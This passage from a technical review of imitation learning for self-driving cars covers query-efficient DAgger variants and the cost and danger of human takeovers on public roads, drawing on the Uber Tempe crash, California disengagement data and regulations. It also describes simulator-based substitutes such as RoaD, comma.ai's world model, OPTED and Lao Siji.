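DAgger asks for a label in every state, although most of driving is uneventful. SafeDAgger uses a second network to decide when a label is worth requesting. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train this network to predict whether the policy's steering is close to the expert's:

$$\mathrm{safe}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert \hat\pi(o(s)) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2 \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

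During training, the expert's answers determine which states count as safe in this sense. Afterwards, the network predicts this from the policy's internal features, without asking the expert. If it predicts a large difference, the expert takes control and the state joins the dataset; otherwise the policy keeps driving and the state goes unlabeled. Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and Zhang and Cho set τ at 0.0025, which allows a difference of 0.05. By this measure, the first cloned policy was safe in about 78% of the training examples.

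SafeDAgger was tested in TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven training tracks, three test tracks and 40 other cars. It added 30,000 labels in each of its first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. After the third round, the policy completed its test laps without a failure. Ordinary DAgger improved much more slowly with the same number of labels, drawn at random from up to 390,000 states per round. The experiment therefore compares how useful the labels were, not how many each method needed for the same result. If DAgger had asked for a label in every state, as the original algorithm does, it would have needed up to 13 times as many in the first round alone.

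The safety network also helped without further training of the policy. When it could hand control to the expert at difficult moments, even the first clone drove the test tracks without failure. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. Results followed a similar trend in another run, where the network predicted the difference one second ahead.

The expert in these tests was a program with access to the positions and speeds of all the cars. It could repeatedly take over for a tenth of a second and return control without losing track of the situation. A person doing this would again experience the switching that Kelly and colleagues blame for bad labels. In *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) chose a rule-based expert because human drivers mislabel states when they can't feel the effect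 of their actions. Their version of SafeDAgger divides unsafe moments into six classes, by whether the car is turning left, turning right or going straight, at low or high speed. In each round it concentrates on the two classes in which the policy is weakest. They report better driving than SafeDAgger with the same number of expert labels.

Another way to choose states is to pick those on which several models disagree. Instead of training several models, *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random. After each drive, it requests labels only for the states where the outputs vary most. In Car Racing, a simple driving game, labelling 20% of the states this way produced a policy that completed a lap in all five runs, compared with two out of five when the states were chosen at random. At 40%, random choice also succeeded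 in all five runs, probably because neighbouring frames are so similar. The paper's text and table contradict each other on the results at 10%. On a simulated running robot, labelling 10% of the states was enough to match DAgger, though neither method reached the expert's level. The paper does not describe its expert.

Disagreement between models is a poor guide to which states need labels when the models share the same mistake. Haridas and colleagues occasionally saw confident wrong predictions, and they warn that these could lead the method to skip labels it needs and repeat the error. In one experiment that started without any data, 30 of the 50 rounds failed in much the same way, which they think may be a sign of this problem. Prakash and colleagues similarly found that choosing uncertain states hardly helped a city-driving policy. Copycat behaviour seems especially likely to escape notice,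 because every model trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut. For example, all the networks might predict braking for a car waiting at a green light.

A driver watching the road would notice that car at once. Automatic selection reduces the number of labels but not the number of drives the learner has to make. If someone at the wheel has to provide the labels, that person has to stay alert for the whole drive, whether 10% of the states need labels or all of them do.

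### When a planner gives the answers

The expert can also be a program whose answers are good but slow. In *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to imitate a planner that optimises the next three seconds of driving in 30 steps and is generally too slow to run at every moment on the road. While the network drove, the planner ran alongside at a slower rate and labelled a sample of the cases in which the network failed. Sun and colleagues preferred the planner to human drivers partly because people handle similar situations differently, which would have given the network conflicting examples.

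Pan, Cheng and colleagues used an automated expert outside the simulator in *Agile Autonomous Driving Using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2018). A planner with costly sensors labelled the driving of a small car on a closed dirt track, and the car's network learned to drive with cheaper sensors. Unlike a human driver, the planner could label every step without fatigue or any need to feel the wheel. Its task was much easier than planning in traffic, since it did not have to predict what other drivers or pedestrians would do.

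## Why is human correction impractical on public roads?

Human drivers have corrected learning policies in simulators, in a car park and on a test site. On a public road, the learner's mistakes could endanger people who have no part in its training. Once the learner drives reasonably well, its mistakes are also far apart, so the expert has to sit in the car, ready to act, for long distances between corrections.

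### Letting the mistake happen

DAgger gets much of its value from the states the learner reaches after a mistake. In the kart game, the learner could drive off the track because the game put the kart back. On a public road, the human driver has to take over before the mistake harms anyone, so the states that would have followed never enter the dataset.

A person can have only seconds to correct a self-driving car's mistake before it becomes fatal. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car approached at about 45 mph, and its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified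 her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it did not use her earlier positions, and it never correctly predicted her path.

The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully at least two seconds before the impact would have stopped in time. Until then the error was recoverable in the sense of DAgger's bound, and correcting it would have caused little more than a jolt. Soon afterwards, no expert could have recovered from it. Leaving a learner in control for those last two seconds would result in the collision and, at ten labels a second, add 20 labels to the dataset. Uber's software used designed rules to track objects and limit its own braking, so the crash is evidence about supervising an unfinished system rather than about imitation learning.

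A company can ask its staff and passengers to accept such a risk, but it can't ask everyone who might cross the road. Taking over can also cause harm. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. In one of the others, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. A program that saved every takeover as a correct action would have recorded steering into the parked car as correct.

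Many useful corrections involve much less danger. If a policy keeps braking at a green light, the supervisor can often let it wait a few seconds before pressing the throttle. Danger therefore rules out on-policy labels for only some mistakes, but these include the most harmful ones.

### Ten million miles for a thousand corrections

If a policy needs one takeover every 10,000 miles, collecting 1,000 corrections takes 10 million miles, or 500 days for a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day. At ten seconds per takeover and ten labels per second, those corrections yield 100,000 labels. An automated teacher labelling one simulated car at the same rate would produce that many in under three hours.

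Cars with testing permits in California covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to company figures collected by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). At that pace, all the permit holders together would need about a year to drive the distance in the example.

The companies also had to report "disengagements", in which the test driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog tallied three companies' reports for that period. The last column extends each company's rate to 1,000 events.

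| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Miles for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 19.2 million |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 60.7 million |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 646,000 |

At that year's mileage, Waymo would need nearly six years to record 1,000 disengagements, and Zoox would need 50. The Zoox figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 disengagements, so the true rate could plausibly be between one per 39,000 miles and one per 99,000.

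A disengagement is also not the same as a correction. *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) quotes the state's definition, which covers both detected failures of the technology and cases where safety requires the driver to take over at once. A sensor may fail even though the policy chose no wrong action. Test mileage can also include cars with no safety driver, which accounted for about an eighth of the 4.5 million miles that *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (California DMV, 2025) reports for the previous year. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but they are enough to show that the invented rate of one per 10,000 miles is plausible.

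Older figures show how corrections become rarer as a system improves. Claims Journal (2018) reported 14 disengagements for Zoox in 2,244 miles, or one every 160 miles. At that rate, collecting 1,000 disengagements would have taken 160,000 miles, nearly 400 times fewer than at the 2025 rate. The roads and the cars may have changed since then, so the ratio doesn't measure the software alone. But a company that relies on takeovers for training data will always get them most easily when its policy is worst.

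### Each new policy needs its own miles

Retraining makes this more expensive, because each new policy makes different mistakes and someone has to drive with it to find them.

Suppose the first policy needs a takeover every 1,000 miles and each round of training doubles that distance. Collecting 1,000 corrections in each of five rounds then takes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million miles, or 31 million in total. More than half of those miles are driven in the last round.

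DAgger also has to choose the best of its policies, which requires further driving. If one policy needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on average and another every 20,000, we would expect ten takeovers from the first and five from the second over 100,000 miles each. By chance, the worse policy would do as well or better about one time in eight. Driving a million miles with each policy would distinguish them fairly reliably, but that single comparison would require 2 million miles of driving.

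### Watching a car that hardly ever fails

Waymo's cars averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement, which at an average of 20 mph is about 960 hours of driving, or 24 forty-hour weeks. The person supervising has to pay attention throughout and then react within seconds.

People monitor automated systems less carefully than they should, a problem the NTSB calls "automation complacency". It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when the system rarely fails. The supervisor therefore becomes less dependable as the policy improves and corrections become scarce. According to Visual Expert, a specialist website, even fairly short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle reduce vigilance and lengthen response times.

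In Tempe, the operator's job was to watch the road and the software, with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

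The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Visual Expert finds this conclusion surprising because the NTSB had accepted that people monitor automation poorly. The operator chose to stream a show, so the crash isn't evidence of how a conscientious supervisor performs. But training by takeover needs millions of supervised miles, so it has to work with the supervisors available, including those who get bored.

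Even a supervisor who gets a warning needs time to respond. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At 45 mph, a car travels 60 metres in that time. This single event does not show how quickly supervisors typically react. The operator also had an alert, which a supervisor would not get from a policy that is confidently wrong.

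Inattention also corrupts the labels for any method that treats a driver's failure to intervene as approval. The Tempe operator started to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact, so such a method would label the several seconds in which the software failed to brake as acceptable driving.

Companies can reduce the problem with more staff. Uber originally put two operators in each car, and the NTSB concluded that removing the second had increased the first operator's workload and taken away a safeguard. Before the crash, supervisors rarely looked at the videos from the operator-facing cameras. Afterward, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time. But at 20 mph, the 10 million miles in the earlier example take 500,000 hours to drive, so two people in each car would work a million hours in total to provide less than three hours of corrective driving.

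Automatic emergency braking doesn't depend on a human staying alert, so it could protect other road users while the learner drives. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted system during autonomous driving, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with ideal sensors and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17. Such a backup makes testing safer, but it cuts the rollout short like any other takeover. The emergency stop is also a poor training example, because the policy should have slowed down earlier.

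### What a test driver may allow

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

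A test driver's duties in California leave little room for DAgger. The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* already required active monitoring and readiness to take physical control. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says that the driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the driving system, and be able to take over immediately. The DMV's January 2026 draft, *Express Terms* (2026), also makes the driver obey traffic law whether or not the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise. A driver therefore can't let the policy run a red light to label the states that follow. The takeovers used in HG-DAgger fit these duties much better.

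Mistakes can also have legal consequences for the company. From 1 July 2026, California police officers who see an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The January draft also limits who can serve as the expert. Test drivers need a largely clean driving record and training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The draft lists changes that require a modified driverless permit, such as new areas, new types of road or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Retraining alone is not on the list, so a company does not have to start again each time it retrains its policy. The driving has to be repeated because of the learning method, not because of this rule.

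The new rules will also make takeovers harder to count, because they replace disengagement reports with reports of takeovers in response to a system failure that prevents the software from driving reliably. The California DMV explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. But a precautionary takeover can be the training example a policy needs, because it shows a person slowing down before anything has gone wrong.

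Other states have required much less. The NTSB found in 2019 that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests at the time of the Tempe crash, and had not created one since. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit plans for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and that experts review those plans. Laxer rules make it easier to put a learner on the road, but they don't make its mistakes less dangerous or its supervisor more alert.

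### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Once a service runs without a driver, nobody in the car can take over, but a company can still employ people to help remotely. The California DMV's draft allows two such jobs. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it can't manage. Under the draft, a company that uses remote driving must tell the DMV which tasks its remote drivers perform and in what circumstances.

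Advice such as "go round the lorry on the left" may be a useful label for a policy that chooses between routes or manoeuvres, but it doesn't specify the steering angle or speed. A remote assistant also usually steps in after the car has recognised a difficulty, so is likely to miss mistakes the car doesn't recognise. In Tempe, the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a remote assistant to assess the scene. A remote driver can steer and brake but can't feel the car respond, and any delay in the connection would bring back the overcorrection that Kelly and colleagues warned about.

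Without human correction, the data left from public roads is mostly recordings. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the adopted text on commercial services, defines a device that records information from the vehicle's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. At ten decisions a second, that covers 300 states the policy reached by its own driving. DAgger requires an expert's action for each such state, but the recording contains none.

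### What supervised fleets collect

Large fleets of customers' cars can collect rare corrections quickly. If a million cars each drove 30 miles a day with a driver-assistance system that the owner had to supervise, one takeover per 10,000 miles would produce 3,000 takeovers a day. The fleet would collect 1,000 corrections in eight hours, compared with 500 days for 100 test cars. California's disengagement figures left out such systems because their level of automation is too low for the state to regulate them as autonomous.

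In 2018, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had tested no vehicles in autonomous mode as California defines it, but gathered data for its Autopilot system through a "shadow mode" in customers' cars. In shadow mode, as the term is usually understood, the software works out what it would do while a person drives. The company can then look for moments when the software's choice differs from the driver's. This is a good way to find hard cases, and the driver's action can serve as a label. But the data are still recordings of an expert's driving, selected for difficulty.

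Takeovers that happen while the policy is driving the car come closer to DAgger, but companies may use them only to find problems. At Uber, an operator who had taken control could press one of two icons, depending on whether the situation had been potentially hazardous, and then reported the event to a supervisor. The icon marked the event for engineers to examine but did not record what the car should have done. The car's logs might contain the operator's steering and braking, but the NTSB does not describe Uber training its software on them.

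Finding a hard case also doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this, but its software had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross there until Uber added one after the crash. With more supervised miles, Uber would have found more examples of a problem that people at the company already knew about.

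Customers' takeovers are hard to interpret. A driver may take over because of an obstacle, because the car is too slow or because the exit is coming up, and you can't tell which from the steering alone. Customers are also no more vigilant than test drivers. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of supervised vehicles in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. A large fleet collects more corrections, but it also exposes more people to this risk, and most of them are not trained test drivers.

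### What more money could buy

Takeovers are rare, and a company needs new ones for each new policy, but it can solve both problems by spending money. With enough cars it can collect as many takeovers as it likes, and it can do so cheaply if customers own the cars. The law also mostly adds cost, since California expects supervised testing and restricts how companies do it. However, the duty to obey traffic law forbids some rollouts no matter how much a company spends.

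Second operators, shorter shifts and cameras can help human supervisors stay attentive, but supervisors have less to keep them alert as the policy improves. More driving cannot remove the problem of danger, even in principle. More miles bring more takeovers, but a responsible driver always intervenes before the car reaches a state where a wrong action can no longer be corrected, and the people outside the car never agreed to let the policy reach such states. The policy can therefore practise in them only where no real people are in the car's path.

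## What replaces the human expert for policies meant for real roads?

Training in a simulator endangers no one, but a policy trained on CARLA's rendered images still has to cope with images from real cameras. Researchers who build policies for real roads therefore often start from recordings of human driving and use software to work out what the car should do once it leaves the recorded path. In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that a teacher's labels help most in states the student has reached itself. Current methods differ in how far they let the policy stray from the recording. Some keep it close, while others let it make its own mistakes and plan a recovery from each one.

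### Shifting the recorded car

The oldest substitute creates off-course training examples without letting the learner drive. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on copies of each camera image, shifted and rotated so that the car appeared off course, with the steering label changed to bring it back. In ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues moved the car sideways in the middle of a recorded drive and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. The model's input was a set of top-down drawings, which were as easy to alter as the maps in *Learning by Cheating*.

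Both methods supply the missing example of a car half a metre off centre. But engineers have to choose the displacements in advance, and neither these nor the noise in Wang and colleagues' recordings covers a car that keeps braking at a green light.

### Pulling the policy back to the recorded drive

CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K) lets the learner drive in simulation but keeps it near the recording. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) introduced it for policies that choose from a fixed list of short movements. At each step, the program takes the learner's *K* most likely actions and carries out the one that ends closest to where the recorded car was next. The label is the action from the whole list that would end closest:

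$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in \text{top }K} d\big(f(s_t,a),\, s^E_{t+1}\big), \qquad \hat a_t = \arg\min_{a} d\big(f(s_t,a),\, s^E_{t+1}\big)$$

Here *f* gives the state that follows an action, *s*ᴱ is the recorded state, and *d* is the distance between two states. The recording replaces the expert, so nobody has to label anything. The conference version, *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025), also reports that collisions fell by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9% in a test on a policy that plans one car's path.

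Most camera-based policies output a path several seconds long, not an item from a list. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, adapted the idea to them. At each step, their policy proposes 64 paths, and the car follows the one closest to the recorded drive over the next two seconds. If even that path is more than 3 metres away on average, the program blends it into the recorded one:

$$\tilde s'_{t+k} = (1-\lambda_k)\,\tilde s_{t+k} + \lambda_k\, s^E_{t+k}$$

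The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over 30 time steps, so the car starts on its own path and ends on the recorded one. RoaD uses the guided drive itself as a new demonstration and trains the policy to reproduce it, without a separate label.

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested this in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes. It represents each scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, and draws what the cameras would have seen from a slightly different position. After learning from 20,000 hours of human driving, the policy made three guided 20-second drives in each of 8,251 scenes.

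On 920 other scenes, the average distance between incidents (collisions or leaving the road) rose from 0.44 to 0.63 kilometres. The policy was at fault for a collision in 2.4% of scenes, down from 5.3%. More cloning on real recordings did not help (0.42 kilometres). Cloning the human drives as redrawn by the simulator raised the distance to 0.50 kilometres, so adapting to the simulator's images explains less than a third of the gain.

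The guidance mattered more than the policy's own drives. When the policy trained on those drives without guidance, the distance rose only to 0.48. A learner's mistakes are therefore of little use as training data until something corrects them. A second round of guided drives raised the distance to 0.66, but collisions went back up to 4.2%.

This kind of correction gets worse as the policy drifts. Suppose the recorded driver went through a junction at 50 km/h and the policy is two seconds late. The recorded car is 28 metres ahead. To catch up within three seconds, the policy's car would have to average 83 km/h, and the gap in traffic that the driver used may have closed. Similarly, if the policy plans to pass a parked van on the left and the recorded driver passed it on the right, a path halfway between the two hits the van.

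Garcia-Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded drive has to remain a good example when the policy deviates slightly from it. Choosing whichever of 64 proposals is closest to the recorded drive keeps the deviations small, but the policy then trains in states it would rarely reach without help. Tighter guidance gives better targets but leaves the policy fewer of its own mistakes to learn from.

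### Correcting towards a known future

comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot, uses a learned correction instead of a blend. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a network to generate the next camera image from the previous images and the car's movement. Such a network is called a world model. The main version had 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings.

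The corrective action comes from the same network, which has a second output called the Plan Model:

1. The simulation starts from a short piece of a recorded drive. The network also receives one second of the same recording from a few seconds later.
2. The student chooses an action, and the world model generates the next image from the car's new position.
3. The Plan Model predicts how a human would get from this position to the later recorded one. A model of the car's motion converts the path into steering and acceleration.
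4. The student, which never receives the later clip, trains to predict that action.

The Plan Model needs the later clip because it learned from human drives, which contain few recoveries. Goff and colleagues found that it did not steer the car out of bad positions without a known destination. When the destination is known, a car half a metre off centre has to return to arrive where the recorded car did.

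This is on-policy labelling with a teacher whose privileged information is the future. The student doesn't have that information, so the problem of the hidden pedestrian could return. If the recorded driver slowed for something that had not yet come into view, the Plan Model might slow before the student's input shows any reason to. Goff and colleagues do not test for this. Lane changes can't be predicted from camera images, so they give the student a signal beforehand.

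Goff and colleagues also trained a student in an older kind of simulator, which estimates the depth of each point in a recorded image and redraws the image from a new position. It works only within about 4 metres of the original position, and the image becomes more distorted with distance. The distortions show how far off course the car is, and the student learned to steer by them. More on-policy labels would not remove this nuisance variable, because the simulator distorts the image at every displaced position where the student could practise. Instead, they added noise to the student's visual features, which limited the features to about 700 bits of information.

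They compared both students with a policy cloned from recordings, using short steering tests in a third simulator, MetaDrive.

| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The clone had the lowest error on recordings and failed most of the driving tests.

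comma.ai then released both on-policy students to drivers. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the first and 40,026 with the second. The system was steering for 48% of the distance with the student trained on redrawn images and 52% with the one trained in the world model. These are the only results here from a finished student on ordinary roads, but they measure use, not safety. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, and there was no cloned policy for comparison. The students also controlled only the steering, while conventional cruise control set the speed.

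A learned world model can also make corrective labels unnecessary. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses one for reinforcement learning and reports fewer collisions and more completed scenes in a 1,000-scene simulated test.

### A new plan from every state

RoaD and comma.ai's method both direct the car towards something the human driver did. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a teacher that plans from wherever the student is. Like Rowe and colleagues' self-play teacher, it was trained by reinforcement learning without camera images, in the PufferDrive simulator. Its inputs are the car's own motion, the positions and speeds of other road users, and a map of the road.

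At each step, the teacher's reward is

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}_{\text{lane}}\,\Delta RC_t + w_g \mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}} - w_c \mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}} - w_o \mathbb{1}_{\text{off-road}}$$

where Δ*RC* is the additional share of the route completed and each 𝟙 is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Progress earns a reward only while the car is close to the middle of a lane and pointing along it. A collision or road departure costs points but does not end the drive, so the teacher also learns what to do after a mistake. Training took 22 million short drives, about a day on one graphics processor, and another six hours adapted the teacher to the scenes in which the student would train.

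The student is a camera policy already trained on human driving or other demonstrations. Its further training repeats four steps:

1. The student drives 32 scenes of 20 seconds in AlpaSim, and nothing pulls it towards the recorded path.
2. At each state it reaches, the program copies the positions of all road users into PufferDrive, where the teacher drives on from the student's position.
3. The program notes where the teacher's car is at the times for which the student predicts waypoints. These positions are the label.
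4. The student trains on its 512 most recent drives and returns to step 1.

With *w*ₖ for the student's waypoints and *w*ₖ\* for the teacher's, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \alpha_k \lVert w_k - w_k^* \rVert_1 .$$

The weights α emphasise the waypoints that the car's controller uses. Unlike the original DAgger, OPTED discards old drives, so the data stay close to the current student's behaviour. It also trains only the part of the network that plans the path, to keep the student from adapting to flaws in the rendered images.

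For the larger student, one round took about nine minutes on eight graphics processors. Driving took 524 seconds, labelling by the expert took 13.5 and updating the network took 6. Expert labels are hard to obtain on public roads, but here they took 2.5% of the time.

### How much OPTED improved driving

Da Col and colleagues trained two students, LTFv6 (a recent version of TransFuser) and VaVAM (a policy built on a video model), in 1,669 scenes and tested them in 441 others. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the recorded path. Otherwise the score depends on how much of the route the car completes, with full marks for 80% or more.

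They compared OPTED with cloning the human drives from the same scenes, and with RoaD-recovery. RoaD-recovery uses only RoaD's blend back to the recorded path, because these students propose a single path rather than 64 to choose from. All figures are averages over three runs, and the collision figure is the percentage of scenes in which the student caused a collision.

| Training | LTFv6 score | LTFv6 km per infraction | LTFv6 collisions | VaVAM score | VaVAM km per infraction | VaVAM collisions |
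|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released version) | 26.5 | 0.23 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 0.08 | 18.6 |
| Cloning | 12.8 | 0.24 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 0.18 | 12.8 |
| RoaD-recovery | 32.9 | 0.42 | 17.1 | 30.7 | 0.22 | 11.0 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 0.43 | 23.4 | 37.1 | 0.25 | 13.5 |

Cloning alone raised VaVAM's score from 3.9 to 25.2, out of a total rise to 37.1. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore came from familiarity with the rendered images and the new scenes. Cloning made LTFv6 better at prediction but worse at driving. It cut the average error on recordings from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but more than halved the driving score.

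The comparison with RoaD-recovery is closer. OPTED's scene scores are 8.9 and 6.4 points higher, but LTFv6 drove almost equally far between infractions with either method. The scene score also counts progress and straying from the route, so OPTED's advantage may come mainly from those. VaVAM's scores varied by several points between runs, and there were only three runs.

LTFv6 caused collisions in 23.4% of scenes after OPTED, up from 10.2%, but Da Col and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't account for distance driven. A drive ends at the first failure, so a policy that soon leaves the road has less chance to hit anything. They find that LTFv6 drives about as far between collisions as it did before OPTED. OPTED therefore made LTFv6 much better at staying on the road but not clearly better at avoiding other vehicles.

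On the private scenes of a public competition, LTFv6's score rose from 25.1 to 32.2 and VaVAM's from 6.7 to 35.8. LTFv6's gain was about half as large as in the main test. The teacher scored 64.8 when Da Col and colleagues converted its driving into waypoints for the same controller, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would fail in many scenes.

On-policy labels also could not make up for a missing input. VaVAM does not receive the car's speed, and on fast roads it often planned a path too slow for the car. The controller then tried to brake harder than it could, and the car swerved. Limiting braking and steering together raised VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6, a larger improvement than OPTED had made over cloning.

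### The cost of exploration and a teacher with memory

To compare OPTED with direct reinforcement learning, Da Col and colleagues used a student with the same inputs as the teacher, because trial and error with camera images would have been too slow. Both methods started from the same clone. OPTED needed about 6,800 drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

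That count leaves out the 22 million drives that trained the teacher. OPTED still needs exploration, but does it in a simulator without images, and one teacher can train many students. The student trained by reinforcement learning also did slightly better, driving 3.47 kilometres per infraction against 2.86 for OPTED's student and 3.17 for the teacher, because it could improve on the teacher's decisions instead of copying them.

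The same tests showed that a better driver can be a worse teacher. Two teachers with a memory of earlier steps scored about 97 to 98, while OPTED's teacher, which has no memory, scored 93.3. But the students of the teachers with memory kept only 66% and 56% of their teachers' distance between infractions, while OPTED's student kept 90%. Those two students also drove much more jerkily.

Da Col and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that a student copies its teacher's style, and the teachers with memory drove abruptly. The second is specific to on-policy labelling. These teachers' decisions depend on memory, but when the program places a teacher in a state that the student reached, the teacher has no memory of getting there. The student can't see the teacher's memory either, which is another case of hidden information. The experiment does not isolate memory as the cause, because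 the teachers also differed in the rest of their network design. The students of the teachers with memory still had higher scene scores (about 97 against 93.0), because that score rewards progress and ignores comfort.

### Correcting only the steering

The teacher can be a simple geometric method instead of a network. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a released openpilot model that could follow a lane and a vehicle ahead but could not turn at junctions. They added the planned route and the car's recent motion to its input, kept its vision network fixed and trained about 5% of its parameters. In the AlpaSim simulator, the geometric teacher then corrected the steering in states that the policy had reached.

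The teacher takes the middle of the route from the map and shifts it by up to half a metre to match the human driver's position in the lane. From the student's position, it computes a smooth curve back to this line. If the car is *e*₀ metres away and parallel to the line, the remaining distance after *t* seconds is

$$e(t) = e_0\left[1 - 10\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^3 + 15\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^4 - 6\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^5\right].$$

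The teacher uses the shortest return time *T* of 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds that keeps sideways acceleration below 4 m/s². On a straight road, a car half a metre off centre returns in 2 seconds, with a peak of 0.7 m/s². From 5 metres away, the return takes 3 seconds. The teacher gives no label if the car is further out or if the curve would pass too close to an obstacle.

The label may speed the car up if it is lagging for no reason, but never slows it down. A separate program sets the speed, using openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

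The procedure follows DAgger for five rounds, and training restarts from openpilot's released weights each round. In two of the rounds, the new states have no target path, and training on them only penalises plans that come within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another road user. The policy can reduce this penalty only by steering.

On 433 test scenes, training on human recordings, including shifted ones, raised the average score from 0.377 to 0.766, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five rounds of driving in the training scenes then added 0.14, bringing the score to 0.907. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came before the policy had driven in any training scene.

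The speed program partly masks the improvement from those rounds. When Gao and colleagues sent the policy's plan straight to the simulator's controller, the score rose from 0.466 before the five rounds to 0.785 after them. In the main test, the first two rounds brought most of the gain, and the last added nothing measurable.

They then removed one part at a time. With three training runs, they treat differences below 0.020 as too small to interpret.

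| Part removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| States with a corrected steering path | −0.117 |
| Shifted recordings | −0.063 |
| States without a target path | −0.008 |
| Speed limit based on the vehicle ahead | −0.150 |

Without the corrected states, the policy failed about as often as after training on recordings alone, so most of the benefit from the student's own driving came from these corrections. The states without a target made no measurable difference once corrected ones were available. In an earlier version without a teacher, they raised the score by 0.111, but only when training penalised plans that came too close to something. As with RoaD, the student's own states helped only when training included some signal of what was wrong with its plan.

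The old method of shifting recordings also remained useful alongside on-policy data. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because shifts cover states near every recorded frame, whereas the policy's drives contain only the mistakes that earlier versions made. These tests all reused drives collected with the complete method, so they show what each part added to the final training, not to the whole process.

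In a comparison on earlier versions of the policy, training it to imitate the human drives from the AlpaSim scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Gao and colleagues explain that when the car is in a state the human never visited, the recording describes a different place and time, with the traffic at a different stage. Their teacher uses only the driver's position within the lane from the recording.

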